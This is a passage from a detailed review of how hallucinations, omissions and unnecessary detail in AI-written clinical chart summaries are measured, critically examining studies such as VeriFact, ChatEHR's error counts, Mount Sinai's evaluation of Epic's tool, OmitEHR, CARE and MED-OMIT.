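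The judge is usually another LLM, which can misread a passage just as the first one did. Zeba and colleagues built a checker that doesn't use an LLM. It splits both the summary and the record into small statements, then compares them using fixed rules for numbers, negation, implication and time, along with a measure of similarity. Fixed rules give the same answer every time, and a person can trace each decision. On 3,786 statements from 104 summaries, the checker had a precision of 0.89 (the share of its positive verdicts that were right) and a recall of 0.82 (the share of actual positives it found). Rules are well suited to catching a wrong dose or date, but they will probably have more trouble with a claim that requires a clinician to interpret several notes together.

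### VeriFact

VeriFact, from Stanford, is among the most thoroughly tested LLM-based checkers. It uses Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download, to split both the summary and every note in the patient's record into claims. It stores the claims from the notes as a searchable collection of facts. For each claim in the summary, it searches this collection by meaning and by matching words, and a second model reorders the results by relevance. The best configurations retrieved 50 facts per claim, each with its date, note type and author type.

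The Llama model then judges each claim, labeling it "Supported" if the facts fully back it up, "Not Supported" if they contradict it or back up only part of it, and "Not Addressed" if they do not mention it. It also writes a short reason for the label, which a clinician can compare with the notes.

To test the system, Chung and colleagues took 100 patients from the MIMIC-III research database. Each patient had two hospital course summaries, the doctor's original and one the Llama model wrote from the notes. The researchers split all the text twice, once into 4,182 sentences and once into 9,108 smaller claims, giving 13,290 statements. Three clinicians from a pool of 25 labelled each statement. This took 1,618 hours, or roughly two and a half minutes per label, which is too long for hospitals to check every summary this way. The majority label became the reference answer, and other physicians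 settled the 478 statements on which the three clinicians had disagreed.

The headline result is that VeriFact matched the reference labels for up to 92.7 percent of statements, whereas the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5 percent. Chung and colleagues write in their abstract that VeriFact appears to exceed the average clinician's ability to check facts. But the first figure is for whole sentences and the second is for the smaller claims. Comparing the same units gives a different picture:

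| Unit in the AI-written summaries | Agreement between clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Smaller claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |

VeriFact still has a clear lead on sentences but almost none on claims. Even this comparison favours the software, because the clinicians' figures measure how often they agreed with one another, and two clinicians who are usually right will disagree when either makes a mistake. If two clinicians each matched the reference labels 94 percent of the time and made mistakes independently, they would agree with each other only about 88.5 percent of the time. By the same rough calculation, an individual clinician would match about 92 percent of the sentence labels. Real mistakes are not independent, because clinicians tend to struggle with the same hard cases, and the clinicians' own votes helped to set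 the reference labels. The calculation still suggests that VeriFact is no better than an average clinician on sentences and may be worse on claims. VeriFact's figures are also for the best of several configurations, tested on the same patients.

The claim in the preprint's results section is more modest, that VeriFact performs as well as individual clinicians. Shah and colleagues cite a later journal version, published in *NEJM AI* under a different title.

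Overall agreement is also a weak measure of how well a checker finds errors. Most claims in an AI-written summary are true, so a checker that approved everything would agree with clinicians most of the time. The clinicians themselves found it hard to agree on which claims were wrong. For claims that at least one of them had labelled "Not Supported", their agreement was only 34 percent, though this figure is low partly because it excludes every claim that all three accepted.

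VeriFact also often confused its two negative labels, choosing "Not Supported" where the clinicians had chosen "Not Addressed". One of its best configurations never used "Not Addressed" for sentences in the AI-written summaries. "Not Supported" roughly corresponds to inaccuracies, and "Not Addressed" to hallucinations. For a similar checker, the combined count of these errors is therefore probably more reliable than the separate counts.

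The doctors' own summaries were harder to check. Clinicians agreed on 73.3 percent of the claims in them, and VeriFact matched the reference labels on 79.2 percent even after the researchers merged the two negative labels. The doctors had used information from ordinary wards and outpatient clinics, and MIMIC-III has no notes from either. If a clinician edited an AI-written draft to include something the patient had just said, the checker would likewise flag a true statement because it wasn't in the notes.

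VeriFact worked better when it retrieved more facts and searched the patient's whole record instead of just the current admission. Performance was still improving at 50 facts, the most the researchers' computers could handle. But retrieving more facts cannot correct errors in the record, because VeriFact treats everything there as true, even a diagnosis that a later note has corrected.

### Error rates in ChatEHR

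Stanford adapted VeriFact to check the summaries that clinicians request from ChatEHR. In July 2025, during the pilot, the checker found an average of 2.49 unsupported claims per summary across 447 summaries. After ChatEHR's general release in September, Shah and colleagues sampled 10 percent of conversations up to 1 December. The 719 summaries in that sample averaged 2.33 unsupported claims each (0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies).

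The unsupported claims were unevenly spread across the 719 summaries. Half had no more than one, so the other half must have averaged about four each to bring the overall average to 2.33. If the sample was representative, ChatEHR wrote roughly 7,000 summaries in those 12 weeks, and they contained more than 16,000 unsupported claims.

The results were slightly better than in the pilot, when 44 percent of summaries had at most one unsupported claim. Nearly all of the improvement was in inaccuracies, which fell from 1.75 to 1.60 per summary, while hallucinations stayed close to the pilot's 0.74. These differences are weak evidence of a real improvement, because the users and their questions had changed and Shah and colleagues give no margin of error for either average.

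Stanford's version also differs from VeriFact in ways that affect the count. It cuts the summary into overlapping pieces of 500 characters (about 80 words) rather than into claims, and retrieves up to 200 similar pieces of the patient's record for each one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then labels each piece of the summary true or false, depending on whether the record supports every clinically relevant fact in it, and generates a one- or two-sentence explanation. A second prompt turns those explanations into a list of hallucinations and inaccuracies, with an instruction not to look for new problems.

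If a piece contains four errors, a two-sentence explanation may mention only two, leaving the other two off the list. An error in the overlap between two pieces could be listed twice. The judge could also flag a true statement if it misses the relevant passage. Shah and colleagues do not report how often clinicians agreed with this judge about ChatEHR's summaries, so the true average could be higher or lower than 2.33.

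Dates are another weak point. VeriFact attaches the date of the note to every fact it retrieves, but the description of Stanford's adaptation doesn't mention this step. A 500-character piece from the middle of a long note may not contain a date, and without one a judge would have difficulty confirming the order of events. Mistakes in the order of events were one of the main kinds of error that the manual review found.

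The second prompt also covered the worst harm that each unedited summary could cause, rated from 1 (no harm) to 5 (death). The paper gives no results for these ratings. The errors behind the average of 2.33 could therefore be mostly trivial, such as a note credited to the wrong author, or include a substantial number of wrong doses.

The method does not count all the claims, so it also cannot produce the percentage in the fourth step of claim-by-claim checking. This makes ChatEHR's results difficult to compare with those of other tools.

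### Mount Sinai's evaluation of Epic's inpatient tool

In August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York released a preprint evaluating Epic's Inpatient Insights. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), a blog post about the preprint, gives the main results. The evaluation covered 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters in a system of seven hospitals.

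The researchers built an automated detector that divides each summary into "atomic content units", which are similar to claims. They developed it on 30 summaries and compared its results with physicians' judgements on another five. In the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79 percent of the 40,452 units as hallucinations.

Yesil Science describes these units as "fabricated", which the result does not establish. A detector can flag a unit because the summary contradicts the record, because the search missed the supporting passage, or because the detector made some other mistake. The result also depends on which notes the detector searched, which Yesil Science does not specify. The tool used an average of only 5.8 percent of each patient's available notes. If the detector searched only those notes, it could miss a contradiction in the others.

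The detector agreed with the physicians on 96.95 percent of the 295 units in its test and disagreed on nine. If it had the same error rate across all 671 summaries, it would be wrong about 3 percent of the units. The true hallucination rate would be 8.7 percent if all of those mistakes were false alarms, in which case about a quarter of the flags would be wrong, and 14.8 percent if they were all missed hallucinations. The reported hallucination rate is uncertain by up to plus or minus 3 percentage points, even if the detector's error rate is the same as in the test.

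The detector's 97 percent agreement with physicians may not hold for other summaries. With only nine disagreements in 295 units, its long-run error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 6 percent. The uncertainty is greater than that range suggests because the units came from only five summaries, and one patient with an unusual illness or poorly organised notes could change the result noticeably. If those summaries were typical, they contained only about 35 hallucinated units to test the detector on. A detector that flagged nothing would have agreed with the physicians on about 88 percent of units, so 97 percent is less impressive than it appears.

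The evaluation also tested whether the tool gives consistent results when it regenerates a summary. Of 385 pairs, 32.7 percent had identical wording and 37.9 percent had the same meaning. Two summaries with different meanings can both be accurate, since they can select different facts. But these differences limit the value of checking a summary once. If a doctor verifies one version in the morning and a nurse generates another in the afternoon, the second may contain claims that nobody has checked.

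### Why the two tools cannot be ranked

The 671 Mount Sinai summaries contained 40,452 units, or about 60 per summary. At 11.79 percent, about seven of those 60 would be flagged. Stanford's average was 2.33, so Epic's tool seems to make three times as many errors as ChatEHR.

| | ChatEHR in routine use | Epic's inpatient tool at Mount Sinai |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 719 | 671 |
| Text judged at one time | Pieces of 500 characters | Atomic content units |
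| All claims or units | Not counted | 40,452 |
| Flagged per summary | 2.33 | About 7 |
| Share flagged | Unknown | 11.79% |

The comparison is unreliable without the total number of claims in ChatEHR's summaries. If they averaged 60 claims, as Epic's did, 2.33 errors would be a rate of about 4 percent, much lower than Epic's. If they averaged 20, the rate would be nearly 12 percent, the same as Epic's. Either length is possible because ChatEHR users can ask for anything from a full history to a few lines about one illness.

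The two methods also count errors differently. Suppose a summary wrongly states that a patient had a heart attack in March and received two stents. Mount Sinai's detector might count the heart attack, the date, the stents and their number as four errors, while Stanford's judge could count the whole sentence as one hallucination. In the VeriFact dataset, splitting the same text into claims instead of sentences more than doubled the number of items to check.

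The same tool can look safe or unreliable depending on whether errors are counted per sentence or per note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* quotes a hallucination rate of 1.47 percent from a study of 12,999 sentences in AI-written clinical notes. If each note had 20 sentences and the errors fell at random, about one note in four would contain a hallucination. Neither rate measures how serious the errors were, and the study's reviewers considered 44 percent of the hallucinations significant enough to affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The study, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025), covered summaries of consultations, which are easier to produce than summaries of years of records.

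The tools also served different purposes. Epic says Inpatient Insights analyses recent data and highlights important updates for clinicians preparing to see a patient. ChatEHR responds to whatever the user types. The two health systems may also differ in their patients and in how detailed the patients' notes are.

A fair comparison would use the same patients and the same request for both tools, and the same checker for all the summaries. Physicians would need to review a random sample of the claims the checker flagged, to measure its false alarms, and another of the claims it approved, to find errors it missed.

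## Missing information and how to detect it

Claim-by-claim checking misses omissions, which were more common than hallucinations in two studies that counted both. Kahl and colleagues' study had 46 comments about omissions and five about false statements. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Kornblith's study of emergency visits, 47 percent of GPT-4's summaries contained omissions and 42 percent contained hallucinations.

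### Three ways a fact goes missing

A radiologist's recommendation to repeat a lung scan in six months can go missing from a summary in three ways:

- The model never received the recommendation, for example because the report fell outside the chosen dates.
- The model received the recommendation and left it out.
- The summary has only a vaguer version, such as "lung nodule seen on CT", with no mention of another scan.

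An investigator can find the cause by looking for the recommendation first in the prompt and then in the summary. An automated check that compares the summary only with the prompt cannot detect facts missing from the prompt, so the check needs to search the wider record.

Facts that a summary states more vaguely are the hardest omissions to classify, because every summary loses some detail. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a consultation in which a patient described highs and lows in her depression. The summary mentioned only "periods of low mood". Of three doctors who compared the two, one thought the summary included the fact and two thought it included it partially. Leaving out the highs could matter, because a patient who has both highs and lows may have bipolar disorder, which doctors treat differently from depression.

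### Why omissions are harder to find than false statements

A reviewer can look for false statements by checking each sentence of the summary. An omission leaves no sentence to check, so the reviewer has to go through the patient's record, decide which facts belonged in the summary, and look for each one.

Reiter points out in *Dont ignore omissions!* (2026) that deciding which facts a summary should have included takes medical knowledge and an understanding of what the reader needs. He also thinks researchers have neglected omissions. When he searched the papers from two large 2025 conferences on language technology, 160 mentioned hallucination and one mentioned omission. A word search is a crude measure, but the gap is very large.

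LLMs also seem to be particularly weak at detecting missing information. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with some lines removed, then asked which lines were missing. Both versions were in the prompt, so the models didn't need to judge importance. For comparison, three of the models also had to find stray lines inserted into poems. All three scored nearly 99.5 percent on a measure that combines how many of the lines a model finds with how many of its answers are right. The same three models scored between 30 and 74 percent when they had to find lines missing from poems.

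Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism by which an LLM relates each word to the other words in its input. A removed line, unlike an inserted one, leaves the model nothing to attend to. Scores rose by 35.7 percent on average when the researchers marked each gap, which supports this idea. The models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a problem for anyone looking for a single missing fact. All 14 models are now old, but a similar weakness appeared in a test on clinical notes in August 2026.

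### Clinical notes with one fact removed

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes that test. The team studied the kind of notes that AI scribes draft from recorded consultations, not chart summaries. Fox works for Composo, which builds evaluation software, and the team designed one of the two detection methods that worked best. The team released its test notes and most of its results, so others can check them.

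To measure whether an LLM judge notices omissions, the researchers needed notes in which they knew exactly what was missing. They first considered using doctors' notes from two public collections as a standard. But when they compared 98 of these notes with the transcripts of the consultations, every note had at least one material discrepancy. The averages were 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. They therefore built their own standard in four steps:

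1. A model listed the facts in the transcript without seeing any note, and other models checked the list.
2. The researchers used the list to repair the doctor's note. The result was the clean note.
3. They removed one fact from a copy of the clean note and left the rest unchanged.
4. A panel of models confirmed that the fact was gone and that the note still read naturally.

The third step was difficult because almost a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the clinical notes. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the final check. The researchers also made notes in which a fragment or a full restatement of the removed fact remained elsewhere. The final test set had 293 notes with a removed fact, 202 with an added or altered statement, and 112 clean notes.

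They then tried eight versions of an LLM judge. Some checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also checked whether anything important was missing. The versions also differed in whether they gave a verdict or a score out of ten, and in whether they judged each note once or eight times.

The main measure was paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note lower than the same note without the flaw, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would give 0.5. The eight versions scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered statements, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

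Detecting omissions is harder in real use, because the judge is given only one note, with no clean version to compare it with. The version of the judge with the best paired score flagged 8.3 percent of the notes with omissions and 6.5 percent of the clean ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two other versions flagged over 40 percent of the notes with omissions, but their false alarm rate (the share of clean notes wrongly flagged) was about 32 percent.

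Changing the instructions had little effect. Composo's own judge had an instruction that omissions were not errors, and deleting it did not help, leaving the detection rate at 13.1 percent. Telling the judge to report omissions raised the rate to 25.6 percent, but its false alarm rate stayed at 12.1 percent, which is high for such a low detection rate.

These results probably understate what a good judge can do. To match typical company budgets, the researchers did not let the judges reason before answering. When they allowed more reasoning, the paired score of one plain judge on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67 on a smaller set of notes. A judge from Google's Gemini family, which always reasons, found about 20 percent of the notes with omissions at a false alarm rate below 4 percent. It was still much better at detecting added and altered statements than omissions.

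### Listing the facts first

Two methods worked better, and both replace the open question "Is anything missing?" with a series of specific ones. In the first, one model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another checks the list and grades each fact's severity. A third searches the note for each fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, and the software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

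The second method does the same in a single prompt, which tells the judge model to list the facts and then check each one. Software that automatically rewrites prompts and keeps the better versions produced this prompt. It did poorly until the researchers gave the model room to reason, which it needed to follow the instruction.

The method with separate steps detected 24.6 percent of the notes that had omissions, with a false alarm rate of 2.7 percent. The single prompt detected 36.9 percent, with a false alarm rate of 6.2 percent. It costs about 5 cents per note, compared with 45 cents for the separate steps. However, the single prompt produces only a score, whereas the separate steps identify the missing fact and its severity, so a clinician knows what to look for.

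To see what these rates would mean in practice, imagine that a clinic checks 1,000 notes, of which 300 have omissions:

| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with omissions found | 74 | 111 |
| Notes with omissions missed | 226 | 189 |
| False alarms | 19 | 43 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 72% |

Most flags would be worth a clinician's time, but a note without a flag would not be much safer than an unchecked one. Of all the notes, 30 percent have an omission, compared with 25 percent of those that pass the check with the separate steps and 22 percent of those that pass with the single prompt.

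The false alarm rates are also uncertain because the test had only 112 clean notes. For the clinic in the example, the 95 percent interval is about 6 to 53 false alarms with the separate steps and 22 to 86 with the single prompt.

Fox and colleagues ran another experiment to find out why the list helps. When they gave an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, its paired score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. A judge that had to give a verdict on every fact reached 0.79. The list accounts for about a quarter of the improvement, and the separate verdicts account for the rest. Averaging those verdicts into one score loses much of the benefit, because each note had about 38 facts to check and one missing fact hardly changes the average.

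When the note still stated the removed fact elsewhere, the separate steps found none of the 57 cases and the single prompt found four. The remaining statement was nearly always under a different heading, where a reader in a hurry may not look, but one can argue that a note which still states the fact has no omission. Excluding these cases raises the detection rates to 31 percent for the separate steps and 44 percent for the single prompt.

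A bigger concern is that both methods raised more false alarms on real notes. The researchers applied the same rules to 261 notes from commercial AI scribes, 87 of which had a panel-verified omission. The separate steps found 52 percent of those 87 notes and the single prompt found 85 percent, but the false alarm rates rose to 22 and 44 percent. In the example of 1,000 notes, that would mean about 157 and 309 false alarms. Some of the flags counted as false alarms in the study may have been correct, because the panel could have missed omissions in notes that it cleared. After the researchers reset the single prompt's cut-off for the scribe notes, it found 32 percent of those with omissions at a false alarm rate of 5 percent. A hospital would need to make a similar adjustment using its own notes.

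Missing information would be harder to detect in chart summaries than in consultation notes. A consultation note should contain most of the important facts from one conversation, so a list of 38 facts is manageable. A long patient record contains thousands of facts, and the checker must first work out which few belong in the summary.

### Learning importance from doctors' summaries

OmitEHR, a system that Lin and colleagues developed at Stanford, checks hospital course summaries for missing information. It learns which facts matter from existing summaries by doctors, who have written them for decades. Each summary shows which parts of the record its author thought worth including.

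The researchers collected 5,000 internal medicine admissions, with 2.9 million sentences in the notes. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini compared each sentence with the doctor's hospital course summary and gave it one of three labels:

- 0 if the summary did not reflect the sentence
- 1 if the summary reflected it indirectly, without a detail such as a value or date
- 2 if the summary stated it directly

About 64 percent of the sentences received a 0, 31 percent a 1 and 6 percent a 2. The researchers then trained a small model on these labels. For each sentence in a new patient's notes, it estimates salience as the probability that a doctor's summary would reflect that sentence, directly or indirectly. It uses the sentence's wording and position, the type of note, and how often other notes repeat the sentence.

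The formula for finding possible omissions is:

O(B) = TopK(S; f_sal) ∩ {s ∈ S : f_cov(s, B) = 0}

Here S is the set of sentences in the patient's notes and B is the AI-written summary. f_sal gives each sentence's salience, and TopK selects the K sentences with the highest values. f_cov compares each sentence with the summary and gives it a coverage label of 0, 1 or 2. The symbol ∩ means that a sentence must meet both conditions, so O(B) contains the most salient sentences that the summary does not reflect at all.

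Lin and colleagues set K to 100. Only those 100 sentences go to an LLM for the coverage check, so the LLM's cost does not grow with the length of the record. Checking one summary takes 18 to 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents, depending on the LLM. If an LLM also rates every sentence for salience, the check costs about six times as much. Labelling the 5,000 admissions for training cost a one-time $678.

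The choice of K also limits what OmitEHR can find. On average, the top 100 sentences in an admission included 52 percent of those that GPT-5-mini had labelled 1 or 2. It never checks the rest, although many may repeat facts in the top 100.

The formula also ignores facts that the summary states more vaguely than the notes, because they receive a coverage label of 1. In a test on 25 admissions, AI-written summaries directly stated 50 percent of the top-ranked sentences, reflected 25 percent indirectly and omitted the other 25 percent. Many of the indirect cases are probably sensible shortening. But if a note described "severe aortic stenosis" and the summary had only "aortic stenosis", OmitEHR could treat the fact as covered. Lin and colleagues also used only notes as source material, so OmitEHR would miss an abnormal laboratory result that was not in the notes.

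It is less clear that OmitEHR's trained model judges salience better than an LLM does. The trained model beat GPT-5-mini at ranking sentences when GPT-5-mini's own labels were the standard. On 300 clinician-labelled sentences, GPT-5-mini did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. When predicting only what doctors would state directly, OmitEHR's model was ahead on the clinicians' labels too. The clinicians' review of actual omissions is therefore more informative than the ranking scores.

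### What two clinicians confirmed

For the review, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote hospital course summaries for the 25 admissions. OmitEHR and a version that used GPT-5-mini to rate salience each listed ten possible omissions in each summary. Two board-certified clinicians judged these independently, with the full notes available and without knowing which system had proposed each one.

| | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini rates salience |
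|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one clinician, per summary | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Confirmed by both clinicians, per summary | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| Summaries with an omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Top proposal confirmed by at least one clinician | 48% | 52% |

Lin and colleagues emphasise that OmitEHR identified 5.64 omissions, compared with 3.32 for the other system. Counting only the omissions that both clinicians agreed on lowers the count but increases OmitEHR's relative advantage to about four to one. The two systems did about equally well on their top choice, so OmitEHR's lead came from the proposals further down its list.

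The two clinicians often disagreed. Of the 141 OmitEHR proposals that at least one confirmed, the other rejected half. They rejected proposals more often because they thought the information was unimportant than because they thought the summary already contained it. Two clinicians with the same notes can therefore count quite different numbers of omissions in the same summary.

Several features of the review could have inflated the counts. Each proposal came with an AI-written explanation of the patient's circumstances, which may have made the missing fact seem more important. The reviewers received no decoys, such as sentences the system had ranked as unimportant, so nobody knows how often they would have counted those as omissions too. OmitEHR also removes only identical sentences, so a missing fact could be counted twice if two sentences worded it differently.

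Even with these reservations, the review is good evidence that models leave out important facts they were given. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the notes from the whole stay, yet 24 of its 25 summaries lacked something both clinicians wanted. A newer model might do better. The review cannot show how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because the clinicians judged only what the systems proposed.

### Does OmitEHR inherit doctors' omissions?

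A system that learns from doctors' summaries could learn to leave out the same information that doctors overlook. In one of the public collections that Fox and colleagues examined, 53 doctors' notes were missing a total of 574 facts, though many were minor and a concise note can reasonably omit some. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, also found clinicians' summaries that lacked detail, including one with a significant omission.

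How much omissions in the training summaries matter depends on whether they are random or habitual. If one tired doctor forgets to mention a patient's blood clot, a model trained on thousands of admissions can still learn that clots are important, because most other summaries of patients with clots will mention them.

OmitEHR cannot detect omissions that most doctors habitually make. If doctors rarely mention that an elderly patient lives alone, the model will learn to give such sentences low salience. They will not reach the top 100, so OmitEHR will never report them missing from an AI-written summary, however important they are to the nurse arranging care at home.

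The clinicians' review shows that much of what OmitEHR proposes is useful, but it does not resolve this objection, because the reviewers could not confirm omissions that OmitEHR missed. In a proper test, clinicians would read each full record, about 580 sentences per admission, and list what the summary should have included before seeing OmitEHR's proposals. Lin and colleagues write that this was beyond their budget, and they acknowledge that doctors' summaries may lack important information.

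The training data also cover only one kind of summary, from one department of one medical centre. Lin and colleagues suggest training future versions to take account of the reader's specialty and clinical question. Developers would also have to choose the training examples carefully. The current system learned from summaries written before LLMs were in wide use, but doctors' future summaries may start as AI drafts, and a system trained on those could treat an AI tool's usual omissions as good practice.

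### Other ways to judge importance

CARE (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Stanford system that shares some of OmitEHR's developers, uses an LLM to judge importance directly. GPT-5-mini rates every sentence in the source five times for importance and five times for coverage. CARE then shows the clinician any sentence whose average scores suggest that it is both important and missing.

CARE's main innovation is how it sets the cut-offs for those two scores. The developers try different pairs of cut-offs on documents whose omissions they already know, then choose a pair that should miss no more than a set share of omissions, on average, in similar documents. They set the limit at 15 percent, with 95 percent confidence. In tests on five sets of documents, CARE met this target, finding 89 to 92 percent of the omissions.

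CARE still leaves clinicians with a great deal to read. It selected 26 to 29 percent of the source sentences for short documents such as X-ray reports and consultations, but 62 to 72 percent for long ones. For one hospital's discharge summaries, it showed the clinician an average of 236 of the 358 sentences in the notes, which defeats much of the purpose of having a summary.

Much of this burden comes from a broad definition of importance. Another model, GPT-5, labelled the omissions used as the standard, with one human-written summary of each document as a guide. For those discharge summaries, it labelled 61 percent of source sentences as important omissions. The AI-written summaries had only about 36 sentences each, so they could not also have covered the more than 200 sentences labelled as omissions, even if some of those repeated each other. Because the labels relied on human-written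 summaries, CARE may also reproduce some of doctors' habits.

CARE helped bring omissions to clinicians' attention in a small study by Bedi and colleagues, in which three clinicians completed 75 reviews. With CARE, the clinician or the software identified 79.0 percent of the omissions, compared with 50.4 percent for clinicians working alone, and the reviews took no longer. But after the clinicians edited the summaries, an automated check found similar reductions in omissions with and without CARE. Clinicians did not score the edited summaries, so the study doesn't show that CARE led to better summaries.

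Some methods don't account for how important the missing information is. *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*, by Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues, proposes a low-cost detector that looks for parts of the source that the summary does not cover. Lin and colleagues point out that it does not model clinical importance, so it has no direct way to distinguish a missing allergy from a missing detail about parking.

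MED-OMIT, by contrast, defines importance by a fact's effect on diagnosis. Schumacher and colleagues designed it for the part of a consultation note that describes the patient's symptoms and history. An LLM first lists up to ten possible diagnoses based on the conversation. It then extracts the facts, finds those missing from the summary, and grades how much each would affect the list of diagnoses. A missing critical fact scores 1, an important one 0.5 and any other 0.1.

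In one example, a woman with heart failure had come to her doctor with fatigue and dizziness. The summary omitted five facts:

| Missing fact | Score |
|---|---|
| Her haemoglobin was low | 1 |
| Her heart function was slightly reduced | 0.5 |
| She had no breathlessness or trouble lying flat | 0.1 |
| She had travelled to Vermont | 0.1 |
| She had eaten two cheeseburgers on the trip | 0.1 |

The total is 1.8, and more than half of it comes from the haemoglobin result, which could explain her fatigue. A simple count would give the cheeseburgers as much weight as the haemoglobin result. The trip to Vermont would matter much more if the doctor suspected Lyme disease, which ticks spread.

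MED-OMIT uses a second score to catch facts of this kind. It groups facts that point to the same underlying problem and gives each fact a score of 1 divided by the number in its group. If four facts all suggest inflammation, each scores 0.25, because a doctor who misses one still has the other three. A fact that is the only evidence for a diagnosis scores 1, even if that diagnosis is unlikely. Each missing fact gets the higher of its two scores, and the summary's total is the sum of these.

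Doctors agreed with MED-OMIT's grades of importance for 89.3 percent of the facts they checked. This figure is probably too high, because the doctors saw the software's grades and only had to change those they disagreed with. They agreed with it 80 percent of the time about whether a fact was missing. Many of the difficult cases involved partial omissions. MED-OMIT counts these as missing facts, such as when "severe pain" has become "pain", so it can catch vague statements that OmitEHR would accept.

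Its definition of importance suits a patient with new symptoms and no diagnosis, but it doesn't suit many hospital summaries. By discharge, doctors usually know what was wrong, and the next doctor needs to know about changed doses, pending results and follow-up appointments. The recommendation to repeat the lung scan in six months might not change the list of diagnoses, yet leaving it out could delay finding a cancer.

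## Unnecessary detail and what counts as relevant

The surest way to avoid omissions is to include almost everything, but each added fact gives the reader more text to search. CARE came close to including that much when it showed clinicians two-thirds of the sentences in one hospital's notes.

### Irrelevant, repeated and long-winded content

A fact is irrelevant if knowing it would not change anything the reader does, like the chicken pox in UC San Diego's colonoscopy summary. Repeated content may be relevant the first time but adds nothing the second. Long-winded content takes too many words to state a useful fact. For example, "The patient has a past medical history that is significant for type 2 diabetes, for which she is currently taking metformin" can be cut from 21 words to five as "Type 2 diabetes, on metformin."

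An editor can remove repetition and wordiness from a summary without knowing who will read it, but whether a detail is relevant depends on the reader. For example, an anaesthetist needs to know about a patient's childhood heart operation, while a dermatologist treating a wart does not.

Researchers define relevance by how the information will be used. Bedi and colleagues count information as essential if a reader needs it to understand the hospital stay, such as the reason for admission, the main treatment decisions and the discharge plan. *ASCRIBE* (2026), which concerns Thai consultation notes, has a separate category for details that might help with later care.

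### Why models include too much

If a fixed prompt doesn't specify whether the reader is a psychiatrist or a surgeon, the model's safest response is to include something for every specialty. Even a prompt written for one specialty may not include the doctor's reason for opening the chart. A cardiologist deciding whether to stop a blood thinner needs the patient's history of bleeding and falls, but a general heart summary may include those facts among ten years of normal test results.

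Developers' attempts to prevent omissions can lead to more unnecessary detail. For example, a prompt that asks for all significant diagnoses may lead the model to include borderline ones.

Copied notes also make repetition more likely. The same diagnosis may appear in 20 notes with slightly different wording, and the model has to recognise that they all describe one illness. The model may also give too much weight to copied trivia, as it can to outdated plans. Splitting a long record into chunks can also cause repetition, because the output for each chunk may list the patient's diabetes.

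### What extra detail costs

At 240 words a minute, 200 unnecessary words in a summary take 50 seconds to read. A doctor who reads 20 such summaries in a day loses about 17 minutes. A hurried doctor may skim instead and miss the one sentence about a new blood clot.

Extra detail can also spread. If a doctor pastes a summary into today's progress note, the chicken pox enters the record again under a new date. The next doctor and the next summary tool then have one more mention of it to read.

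### Relevance precision and relevance recall

Two measures describe the balance between too much and too little:

- Relevance precision = relevant facts stated ÷ all facts stated
- Relevance recall = relevant facts stated ÷ all relevant facts in the record

Low precision means a lot of unnecessary detail, and low recall means many omissions. Suppose a patient's record contains 20 facts that are relevant to the reader's task, and two tools summarise it:

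| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stated | 15 | 40 |
| Relevant facts stated | 12 | 18 |
| Irrelevant facts stated | 3 | 22 |
| Relevant facts missing | 8 | 2 |
| Relevance precision | 80% | 45% |
| Relevance recall | 60% | 90% |

Researchers often combine precision (P) and recall (R) into a single F1 score, 2PR ÷ (P + R), which gives them equal weight. Summary A scores 0.69 and summary B scores 0.60, so A appears better by this measure, but a clinician may weight precision and recall differently.

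Summary B has 19 more irrelevant facts than summary A but six fewer omissions, so it is the better summary if one omission does more harm than about three irrelevant facts. This is likely when the reader is a nursing home doctor who has just received the patient and cannot open the hospital's chart, because the doctor may never learn what the summary left out.

The balance changes if the reader will also open the chart. Suppose the reader finds half of the missing facts there, so that summary A leaves four undiscovered and summary B leaves one. B is then better only if an omission does more harm than about six irrelevant facts. A family doctor who has known the patient for years and has the chart open may reasonably prefer A.

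Summary B's advantage also depends on the doctor reading all of it. A doctor who takes in a random half of its facts will pick up about nine relevant ones on average, fewer than the 12 they would get from reading all of Summary A.

Neither measure accounts for how much each fact matters. Summary A's eight omissions could include a penicillin allergy or consist entirely of minor details. The measures also count facts instead of words, so a long-winded summary can have perfect precision.

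Doctors' ratings show something like this trade-off between completeness and relevance. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, reviewers agreed that a summary had no unnecessary information in 40.5 percent of ratings for GPT-4 and 91.9 percent for clinicians, although GPT-4 was less likely to omit something important. Both had instructions to write about 100 words, so a longer word limit cannot explain the difference. Physicians who tested chart summaries in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* rated 89.7 percent of them comprehensive but only 65.5 percent relevant.

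### How far doctors and models agree

The example assumes that everyone agrees which 20 facts are relevant. *MedPAIR* (Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models agree with doctors in training on a simpler task. Thirty-six trainees answered exam-style questions about patient cases, then labelled each sentence of the case as highly relevant, of low relevance or irrelevant. The final set had 1,300 questions, with an average of 21 sentences per case.

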